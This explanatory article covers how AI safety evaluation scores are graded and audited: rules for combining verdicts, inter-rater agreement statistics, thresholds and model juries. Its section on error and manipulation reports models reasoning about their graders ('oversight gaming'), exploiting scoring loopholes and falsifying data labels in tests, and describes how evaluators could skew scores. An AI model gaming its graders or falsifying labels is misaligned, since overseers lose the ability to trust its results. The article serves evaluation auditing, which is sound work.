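# Auditing the grading of AI safety evaluations: grader agreement, per-grader records and audit trails

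## How a safety evaluation turns graded answers into a score

A safety evaluation tests how likely an AI model is to cause harm, or to help someone else cause it. Testers give the model a set of tasks, graders judge what it did, and the testers calculate a score from those judgements, usually a percentage. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that the company, which makes the Claude models, uses such scores to help decide whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should work on. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on these tests.

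Much of this testing happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company hoping to release a model is therefore often the one grading it, and an outsider may see only the final percentage. To check that percentage, the outsider needs to know how it was produced.

### From a response to a published figure

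Suppose a tester asks a model to write a fake news story. The request is the task, and the model's reply is the response. An item is what the grader grades. For a chatbot, the item is usually one response. For an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools over many steps, it is the whole run, and the grader works from a transcript of what the model received, wrote and did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader who reads only the agent's closing message can therefore pass an agent that booked nothing.

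Models also answer the same question differently from one try to the next. To account for this, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) typically collected five answers per question in its question-and-answer tests and averaged the grades, according to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*.

The grader applies a rubric, the written criteria for each grade. AISI's rubrics defined what made an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect, and its sample instructions to graders add a fourth grade for a model that declines to answer. The extra grade matters because Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often look at correct answers both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions the model attempted. A model that refuses half the questions and gets the rest right would score 50% on the first measure and 100% on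 the second.

The grader's decision on an item is the verdict, and not every item gets a verdict that counts toward the score. AISI's *Scoring Policy*, in the manual for Inspect, its open-source testing software, gives an example of a run with four items. One answer is correct, one is incorrect, the scoring code crashes on the third, and on the fourth a model acting as grader returns text from which the software cannot extract a grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it includes only the first two items in the denominator. If the crash had happened earlier, while the tested model was still working, the tester could have turned on a setting that grades unfinished work. If the unfinished work were graded incorrect, the accuracy would be one third.

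The final step is to publish a figure. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, the main figure for difficult conversations is a "safe completion rate", which measures how often the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI warns against comparing it with most scores in older cards because the policies, graders and datasets keep changing.

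### Programs, models and people as graders

A grader can be a program, a language model or a person. (Papers also call a model grader an "LLM judge" or an "autograder".)

The simplest program used in safety testing searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts the response as harmful if it finds none. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found this method in 14 of the 76 papers they reviewed on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful output. The method is fast, cheap and consistent, but it makes mistakes easily. In one of their examples, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The program records a successful attack because the response contains no refusal phrase. Programs do much better when the question has a definite answer, such as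 whether an agent created a certain file.

Evaluations use model graders when answers are open-ended and too numerous for people to read. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used test set, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each response harmful or not harmful. The share labelled harmful is the main result in tests of this sort. Zhang's main experiment needed 28,812 verdicts, which would be very tedious for a human panel to produce.

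People grade answers that take expertise to judge, and they check the other graders. In Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, expert teams wrote reports with the model's help and graders scored them. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Because experts are slow and expensive, AISI had them grade only a sample, typically 50 answers per evaluation for each substantially new model, and compared their grades with the model grader's.

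### Two graders and 200 responses

Someone still has to combine the graders' verdicts. Suppose graders A and B each label the same 200 responses harmful or safe. Each labels 12 harmful, but only 4 responses get that label from both.

| | B: harmful | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **A: safe** | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| **Total** | 12 | 188 | 200 |

If a response counts as harmful only when both graders call it harmful, the harmful rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%. If the evaluator averages the two graders' rates, which are both 6%, the result is 6%. If a response counts when either grader calls it harmful, then 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 responses count, and the rate is 10%. The same verdicts can therefore produce published rates that differ fivefold, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

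None of these rules is correct in general. Requiring both graders to flag a response makes sense for someone who wants only confirmed cases, and accepting a flag from either makes sense where missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. Averaging the two graders' rates does not show how many responses both flagged. The average would be 6% if A and B had flagged the same 12 responses, and also if they had flagged 24 different ones between them.

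The evaluation software Inspect can also take the most frequent verdict or require more than half, according to AISI's *Multiple Scorers*, or it can keep every verdict side by side. Voting can't settle the 16 responses on which graders A and B disagree. A third grader could decide them, a step known as adjudication, and the rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 10%, depending on that grader's verdicts.

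Real panels of graders also disagree. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated graders over the same 1,040 responses. All eight called 918 of them unsuccessful attacks and 10 successful, and they split over the other 112. Counting an attack as successful only if all eight graders flagged it would give a success rate of about 1%, while counting it if any grader did would give about 12%. One of the researchers had labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 successful attacks, 39 of which were among the disputed 112.

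### Error and manipulation

A score can be wrong because of error, which is a wrong grade or figure that nobody intended, or manipulation, which is steering the score towards a wanted result. In the table below, the developer is the company that built the model, and the evaluator is the team that runs the test. That team may well be part of the same company.

| What goes wrong | Kind | Who could do it |
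|---|---|---|
| Unclear rubric | Error | Whoever wrote it, developer or evaluator |
| Grader bias | Error | An individual grader, human or model |
| Software fault | Error | The evaluator, or a developer who supplies the tools |
| Changed grades | Manipulation | A grader, for their own verdicts; an evaluator or developer with access to the files, for anyone's |
| Grader chosen for leniency | Manipulation | The evaluator or developer |
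| Selective re-running | Manipulation | The evaluator or developer |
| Influence on one's own grade | Manipulation | The tested model |

Small differences in a rubric's wording can change a model's score substantially. Zhang wrote twelve versions of the instructions to the model grader, all with the same definition of harm, and applied each to the same responses. The harmful rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rephrasing, and it was largest for requests involving copyright, where it is often debatable whether a response does harm. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording is right.

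Bias is a consistent lean in one direction. OpenAI's moderation classifier, one of the eight graders in Wan and colleagues' comparison, flagged 34 responses from the model Llama-3 that the human annotator had not counted as harmful. Thirty-two of them were refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or weapons. The classifier scores the response without the request, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb.

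Software faults happen to well-funded teams as well. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of ability rather than safety, partly because the grading program rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up, it scored 95%.

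When the counts are low, an evaluator can manipulate the score by changing very few verdicts. In the 200-response example, A and B both judged four responses harmful, so the both-must-agree rate is 2%. Changing A's verdict to safe on two of those four cuts the rate to 1%.

A developer can lower a model's reported rate of harmful compliance by choosing a convenient grader, without tampering with any grades. *MUSE* (2026) compared two candidate model graders on 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o put the rate of full compliance with harmful requests at 12.1%, and GPT-5.2 put it at 4.7%. The team chose GPT-5.2 and gave the decent reason that GPT-4o was also playing the attacker and was one of the models under test. But a developer who only wanted the lower number could have made the same choice and published the same 4.7%.

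Scores vary by chance between runs, so a developer can make a model look safer by running a test several times and publishing only the best result. If a model gives harmful responses 6% of the time, the best of five 200-response runs will show a rate of about 4% on average. This selective re-running is harder to spot because evaluators also need to repeat items after crashes. Inspect has a setting for such repeats, which can generate a new answer from the tested model.

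The tested model should have no access to the grading files, but it can still behave with the grader in mind. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A model can also exploit loopholes in the scoring. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often this happens across 25 scenarios and got 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, with several other developers' models in double figures. Even at the best models' low rates, a test with thousands of items would contain dozens of such cases.

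Model graders could themselves misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. Labelling data is similar enough to grading responses for this to be a concern, though the tasks are not identical.

### Reliability, validity and the audit trail

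Reliability here is the degree to which different graders give the same items the same grades. Statistics that measure it can correct for the agreement expected by chance. Validity is the degree to which a grade measures what it is said to measure. A test can be very reliable but have little validity. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan relays the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, and graders could all agree that it had refused, but it would fail a user in crisis who needed support.

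An audit trail is the set of records that lets someone else reconstruct how a score came about and what anyone changed afterwards. The change log on OpenAI's Astra card is a small, public part of an audit trail. Its HealthBench entry gives the date of the correction and the reason, a misconfiguration, but omits the old values and the details of what was misconfigured.

For graders A and B, reliability concerns the 16 responses on which they differ, while validity concerns all 200, including the 180 that both called safe. The audit trail would show whether A's count was 12 from the start.

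People hold four main views about what matters most in making a score trustworthy. The first is that a score is reliable enough to use if the panel of graders agrees. The second is that graders can agree and still be wrong, so someone must test them against expert judgement. The third is that evaluators should keep every grader's verdict on every item, so that others can see the disagreements and recompute the score under a different rule. The fourth is that protecting the records comes first, because a complete set of verdicts is little use if somebody can alter it unnoticed.

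## How agreement between graders is calculated

The simplest measure of agreement between two graders is percent agreement, the number of items they graded the same divided by the total number of items. In the 200-response example, graders A and B agreed that 4 responses were harmful and 180 were safe, so their percent agreement is 184 out of 200, or 92%.

Agreement among more than two graders can be calculated in more than one way. All eight graders in Wan and colleagues' comparison agreed on 928 of 1,040 responses, which is 89%. Averaging agreement across all pairs of graders would give between 94% and 97%, because many pairs still agree on a response when the full panel doesn't. A reader who sees only "agreement was 95%" can't tell which method the evaluator used.

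Percent agreement makes no assumptions about the graders or the labels, so it is worth publishing alongside any other statistic. But it can be high even when the grading is poor. Two graders who label nearly everything safe will match most of the time, even if they don't read what they are grading. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives an example in which two observers match on 68% of subjects although their ratings are unrelated.

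### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). The idea is to estimate how often the graders would match if their labels were unrelated, and then to measure how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance.

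The expected agreement comes from how often each grader uses each label. A and B each labelled 6% of the responses harmful and 94% safe. If their labels were unrelated, both would choose "harmful" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of responses and "safe" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%. That adds up to an expected agreement of 88.72%, so:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 = 0.29

A and B would match on about 177.4 responses by chance alone. They matched on 184, which is 6.6 more than chance, and the maximum possible was 22.6 more than chance.

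Cohen's kappa is suited to evaluations in which the same two graders label every item and the labels have no order. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that many evaluations of AI agents don't fit this design because they draw graders from a rotating pool. Caban also objects to calculating kappa between repeated runs of a single model grader, since this involves no second grader and measures only whether the grader is consistent with itself.

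### Larger panels and missing grades

Joseph Fleiss extended the method to larger panels in *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters* (1971). Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of grader pairs that match on each item. If m graders label an item and n of them choose a given label, then:

agreement on the item = the sum over all labels of n(n − 1) / m(m − 1)

When two of three graders choose "harmful" and the third chooses "safe", one of the three possible pairs of graders matches, so agreement on that item is 1/3. The average over all items is the observed agreement. To get the expected agreement, the evaluator pools all the verdicts, squares each label's share and adds up the squares. Both figures then go into the same formula as before. Because the verdicts are pooled, different graders can grade different items, as long as every item gets the same number of grades.

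Krippendorff's alpha drops even that condition. It comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and Klaus Krippendorff explains it in the textbook *Content Analysis* (second edition, 2004). It works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A and B disagree on 16 of 200 responses, a proportion of 0.08. Together they gave 400 verdicts, 24 "harmful" and 376 "safe". Two verdicts drawn at random from these 400 would differ with probability 2 × 24 × 376 / (400 × 399) = 0.113. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.113 = 0.29.

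Alpha and Cohen's kappa give similar values for two graders with unordered labels and no missing grades. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing between these measures, describes them as mathematically equivalent in that case, but they differ when one grader is stricter than the other. Suppose A had flagged only the 4 agreed responses and B had flagged all 20. Percent agreement would still be 92% and alpha would still be 0.29, but kappa would rise to 0.31, because its expected agreement falls when the graders use the labels at different rates. It is a bit odd that kappa rises when the graders differ more in strictness, though the effect here is small.

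Alpha is calculated from whatever pairs of verdicts exist, so it can still be used when some grades are missing. It can't correct for why they are missing. If a model grader tends to return an unreadable grade on the most disturbing responses, alpha will mostly measure agreement on the less disturbing ones.

### Ordered grades and numerical scores

The calculations so far treat every disagreement as equally bad, which is wrong for a harm scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 against a 5 matters much less than a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) gives partial credit for grades that are close. The formula stays the same, but each pair of grades counts towards observed and expected agreement according to its weight. On a five-point scale, graders who are one point apart get 75% credit with linear weights and about 94% with quadratic weights, while graders at opposite ends get none with either.

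The weights can change the result noticeably. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) worked through 200 invented cases with three categories. Plain kappa was 0.43, and weighted kappa, which gave credit for some disagreements, was 0.51. An evaluator should therefore fix the weights before seeing any grades. Some rubrics don't form a single scale. For example, AISI's grade for a model that declines to answer has no natural place between correct and incorrect.

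For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between graders + leftover variance)

The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give very different results. Suppose grader C scores three responses 2, 4 and 6 for harmfulness, and grader D scores them 4, 6 and 8. The variance between responses is 4, the variance between graders is 2, and there is no residual variance. The absolute-agreement version gives 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The consistency version leaves out the variance between graders and gives 1, because D's scores are always 2 points higher than C's. If the evaluator plans to publish the average of the two scores, the variance between graders is halved and the absolute-agreement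 version gives 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80.

James lists six standard forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which go back to a 1979 paper by Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss. The choice depends on whether the same graders score every item, whether they stand in for a larger pool of possible graders, and whether the published score is one grader's or an average. Absolute agreement is the version that matters when a fixed cut-off decides something, such as whether any response scores above 7, because D's extra two points could change the decision. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, states that weighted kappa with quadratic weights is an estimate of the ICC.

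The table below matches grading designs to agreement measures. It mostly follows Caban's rules and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter. AC1 is an alternative way of correcting for agreement by chance.

| Graders per item | Fixed or rotating | Scale | Missing grades | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed | Unordered labels | None | Cohen's kappa or AC1 |
| 2 | Fixed | Ordered grades | None | Weighted kappa, or alpha with an ordinal distance |
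| 2 | Fixed | Numerical | None | ICC, absolute agreement |
| 3 or more | Fixed | Unordered labels | None | Fleiss' kappa or AC1 |
| Same number for every item | Rotating | Unordered labels | None | Fleiss' kappa or AC1 |
| 3 or more | Either | Ordered or numerical | None | Alpha with a distance suited to the scale |
| Varies | Either | Any | Some | Alpha |

None of these measures applies to a single grading program working alone, since it has nobody to disagree with.

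### When harmful responses are rare

Suppose A and B grade a different set of 200 responses. They agree that 92 are harmful and 92 are safe, and they disagree on the other 16, with each grader labelling 8 as harmful that the other labels safe. They again agree on 92% of the responses, but every chance-corrected figure is different.

| | Harm rare | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 4 | 92 |
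| Split | 16 | 16 |
| Both safe | 180 | 92 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance, for kappa | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The difference comes from how much disagreement chance would produce. In the balanced set, graders whose labels were unrelated would disagree on half the responses, and A and B disagree on 8%, about a sixth as many. When harm is rare, graders with unrelated labels would disagree on only 11.3%, because both would label nearly everything safe. The same 8% is about 70% of that, so kappa drops to 0.29.

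The graders could be equally accurate on both sets. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, analysed two graders who are equally accurate on both labels and make their mistakes independently. Under those assumptions, we'd expect both columns of the table from a single pair of graders who are each right 95.8% of the time. Half of the responses in the balanced set are truly harmful, compared with only about 4 of the 200 in the other set. Each grader would catch nearly all of those 4 and also flag about 8 safe responses by mistake.

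Statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that it tends to appear once about 60% of items have the same true label. Most safety tests are well past that, since developers train their models not to give harmful responses. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the human annotator counted under 5% of the responses as successful attacks. As models get safer, the same graders will show a lower kappa on a new model than on the one before it.

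Alpha can be zero even when a grader is almost perfectly consistent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six model graders gave the same verdicts on a chatbot's answers in English and in translation into five other languages. On 300 answers to requests such as financial advice, the grader Command-A was 99.89% consistent about whether the chatbot had refused, but its alpha was 0.00. A single differing verdict among the 1,800 (300 answers in six languages) would produce exactly those two figures. On requests involving violence and similar harms, where refusals were common, its consistency was lower, at 95.97%, but its alpha was 0.91. Another grader, GPT-4o-Mini, was 100% consistent on whether the advice was safe, and the paper prints a dash in place of its alpha. Alpha is undefined when every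 verdict is the same, because expected disagreement is then zero.

A low alpha can also reflect a real dispute between graders that a different formula wouldn't resolve. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the six graders with each other on the safety of the English advice, percent agreement was 74% and alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while other graders rated most of them acceptable.

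### The argument over AC1

Gwet attributes the paradox to the way kappa estimates chance agreement, and proposes AC1 as a replacement. In Gwet's account, a grader either knows the right label or guesses at random between two labels. A guess matches the other grader's label half the time, so chance agreement should be half the share of items on which at least one grader guessed.

Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels split. Where p is the average share of items labelled harmful, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all the labels are the same. For A and B it is 4 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.2256, and half of that is 0.1128:

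AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91

With more than two labels, the expected agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. A weighted version, AC2, handles ordered grades.

People who favour AC1 argue that a measure of agreement should be high when graders nearly always agree. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* applies both measures to diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, on which four pairs of clinicians agreed 88% to 100% of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1. Gwet ran simulations in which 95% of items had the same true label and graders guessed 5% of the time. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and AC1 was within 1% of it. But the simulated graders guessed by tossing a fair coin, as AC1 assumes, which favoured AC1.

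The case for kappa is that graders easily agree about responses that are obviously fine. Grader B agrees with 96% of grader A's "safe" labels but only a third of A's "harmful" labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues accept that rare labels can lower alpha and kappa even when graders match frequently, but they still regard high percent agreement with a very low alpha as a sign that one label dominates, not as evidence of reliable grading.

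A more serious objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when graders answer at random. If two graders each flagged a random 6% of responses, they would agree on 88.7% of them, and their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.87. Gwet could answer that a grader who guesses would flag about half the responses, so one who flags only 6% must mostly know the answers. That might be a fair assumption about a doctor, but it is much less convincing for a model grader, which can have a strong habit of answering "safe" without being good at spotting harm.

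Gwet's example of the paradox has the same weakness. Two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative and agree on 118 of them (94%), yet kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet treats this result as plainly wrong, although all 118 matches are positives. The raters gave 7 negative labels between them but never both labelled the same person negative, so the data provide no evidence that they could recognise a negative case.

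Kappa or alpha is a better choice than AC1 for a published rate of harmful responses, because the rate depends entirely on which responses are flagged as harmful, and AC1 mostly reflects agreement on the easy, safe majority. Still, a reader who sees only 0.29 could conclude that A and B are careless, when each may be right 96% of the time. The simplest remedy is to publish the counts next to the coefficient (4 both harmful, 16 split, 180 both safe), which takes one line for two graders.

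### How much a few responses can move the result

The 200 responses are a sample, and another 200 would give a somewhat different kappa. Evaluators show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Cohen's original formulas made these intervals too wide, and Fleiss and colleagues corrected the formulas in 1969.

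For A and B, the corrected formula gives a standard error of 0.129 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.54. The true kappa could be barely above chance or nearly twice the reported figure. The balanced set has the same number of responses and disagreements, but its interval is 0.76 to 0.92. AC1's interval in the rare-harm set is also narrow, from 0.86 to 0.96, but AC1 hardly depends on the harmful responses there.

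Kappa's interval is so wide because the estimate depends heavily on a few responses. Changing A's verdict from harmful to safe on two of the four agreed cases would cut kappa from 0.29 to 0.13. If B had instead flagged two more of the responses A flagged, kappa would have been 0.42. In the balanced set, changing two of A's agreed verdicts from harmful to safe would only lower kappa from 0.84 to 0.82. To narrow the interval to 0.10 on either side of the estimate at the same rates, the evaluator would need about 1,300 responses instead of 200.

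Even a wide confidence interval can understate the uncertainty. In Gwet's simulations, the formula for kappa's standard error gave less than half the true value with 20 items, but was nearly right with 100. Gwet's intervals also treat the graders as fixed, so they account for how agreement might vary with a different set of responses, but not with two different people or another model doing the grading.

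### Where the thresholds come from

The most common scale for interpreting a coefficient comes from J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). It labels agreement as slight (up to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) or almost perfect (above 0.80). Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. On their scale, A and B show fair agreement, though the confidence interval extends from slight to moderate.

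*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that Landis and Koch's bands are inappropriate for describing AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. An evaluator who ignored this could call A and B's agreement "almost perfect" by reporting AC1 instead of kappa for the same verdicts.

Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter and have a clearer purpose. *Content Analysis* sets an alpha of at least 0.800 as the standard for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. These thresholds were advice to researchers who code texts, and they do not refer to AI or to decisions about releasing a product.

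Caban proposes three thresholds for AI evaluations, based on what depends on the score:

| Use of the score | Minimum alpha | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring what a model can do | 0.67 | Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 | Caban's own proposal |
| Deciding on release, compliance or regulatory reporting | 0.80 | Caban's own proposal, equal to Krippendorff's standard for reliable conclusions |

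It makes sense to require more agreement when more is at stake, but there is little evidence for the exact thresholds. Caban offers no data showing that evaluations with agreement above 0.70 lead to better safety decisions than those just below it. Caban acknowledges that a separate minimum of 0.70, for the ICC between simulated and real users, is a round number set just above Krippendorff's 0.67. The thresholds are also hard to meet in practice. Caban's own survey of published papers reached an alpha of only about 0.55 on its central judgement, below even the exploratory minimum. When graders fall short, Caban recommends treating this as a sign that what is being graded needs a clearer definition, and keeping the threshold unchanged.

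James reports that researchers have criticised fixed cut-offs as too rigid for subjective tasks, and that some would prefer to judge agreement by repeating the grading and comparing the results.

A fixed cut-off is even harder to defend when one label is rare. Under Gwet's assumptions, if half the responses are harmful, two graders must each be right about 94.7% of the time to reach a kappa of 0.80. If only 2% are harmful, they must be right about 99.5% of the time, making roughly a tenth as many mistakes. The results for alpha are almost identical. As a developer's models become safer, it would therefore need more accurate graders to meet the same cut-off.

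## The view that agreement within a panel makes a score reliable

An evaluator who holds this view has several graders judge each response, combines their verdicts, and trusts the score if the graders mostly agree. The main argument is that the other graders can outvote one grader's mistake. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of responses, and exactly two on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, so a majority vote will be right on 89.6%. A majority vote would be right 94% of the time with five such graders and 98% of the time with nine. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right in a bigger group.

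In safety testing, a majority vote helps catch harmful responses only if the graders are right on more than half of them. If three graders each independently catch 40% of the harmful responses, a majority vote catches 35%, which is worse than any of them alone. If 5% of all responses are harmful and no grader raises a false alarm, each grader is still right on 97% of all responses.

Using several graders also makes their quirks easier to spot. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had 26 models grade answers to Thai bar-exam questions. One, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave each of 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 out of 10. An evaluator who used only Haiku might have concluded that the candidates fell into two groups. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, had models from four companies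 grade the same 200 medical responses, and found that graders tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked most cautious. With a single grader, Afrasyab could not have told favouritism from general leniency.

A panel also stops any one grader from deciding the result. In the *MUSE* comparison, switching from one grader to another more than halved the reported rate of full compliance. On a panel of three, swapping one grader for a more lenient one, or tampering with one grader's verdicts, changes the outcome only where the other two disagree. But a developer who picks the whole panel can still pick three lenient graders.

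### Model juries

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed using a panel of small models from different companies instead of one large model. Their jury was Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, its kappa with human graders was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, then the usual choice. The jury also cost seven to eight times less to run. On another set of questions, its errors varied less across the tested models, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

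Much of the jury's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4 doing badly at this task, partly because it was poorly instructed. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku, the jury's best member, was about as good as the jury. It reached 0.749 alone on the same questions and narrowly beat the jury on another dataset.

Two later papers report more impressive results, and both compared a jury of models with people. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of safety across languages, three models labelled responses harmful or harmless by majority vote. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of the labels in a sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a model jury's scores were closer to those of expert panels than a second human panel's scores were, although the second panel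 rescored only 30 cases. These comparisons are good reasons to trust those two juries, but agreement among the models would not have been enough to establish either result.

### A jury for responses to users showing psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested a jury on a safety question where mistakes could do serious harm. They took published case descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations and had Claude rewrite them as messages to a chatbot. Four models replied to 16 of these messages. In one message, the user claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack from forces that looked like green shadows. Llama advised the user to create a "physical or metaphysical" protective barrier.

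The team worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Each grader applied all seven to 64 responses, giving 448 verdicts. Two people graded every response separately, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The team compared this human consensus with the verdicts of three model graders and with the three models' majority vote.

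| Grader | Kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Jury of all three | 0.74 |

The jury did slightly worse than Gemini alone, so voting did not produce the gain expected from independent graders. It still reduced the risk of relying on a weaker grader, because an evaluator without human labels would not have known that Gemini was the best of the three and might have chosen Kimi. The jury came within 0.01 of Gemini and was well above the average of 0.66.

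Agreement varied widely between criteria, which the overall figure doesn't show. The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether the response failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check. It was only 0.34 on whether the response encouraged or embellished the delusion, as Llama did with its protective barrier. Each figure comes from only 64 responses, so they could change a lot in a larger test. The two human graders had no clinical training, though clinicians had advised them. A kappa of 0.74 therefore means the jury often matched two careful laypeople, and clinicians might have graded differently.

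### When graders make the same mistakes

The 89.6% figure depends on the graders' mistakes being unrelated. If three graders each get 20 out of 100 responses wrong, the accuracy of their majority vote depends on how those mistakes overlap.

| How the mistakes overlap | Majority wrong on | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10.4 on average | 89.6% |
| All three graders wrong on the same 20 | 20 | 80% |
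| All three wrong on the same 10, and each wrong alone on another 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Each pair of graders wrong together on a different 10 | 30 | 70% |

When the graders share all their mistakes, the gain from voting disappears. In the bottom two rows, every pair of graders shares exactly 10 mistakes, so the correlation between any two graders' mistakes is 0.375 in both. Yet the majority is right 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. An evaluator who knows only the average correlation can't tell whether voting helps.

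The average correlation is still a useful warning. Statisticians use it to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent graders with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the panel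 above 2.6 independent votes.

People often disagree about these sentences too, so a verdict counted as wrong sometimes matches the view of a minority of people. But Kohli got a similar estimate, 2.0 effective votes, on a test with definite correct answers, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%.

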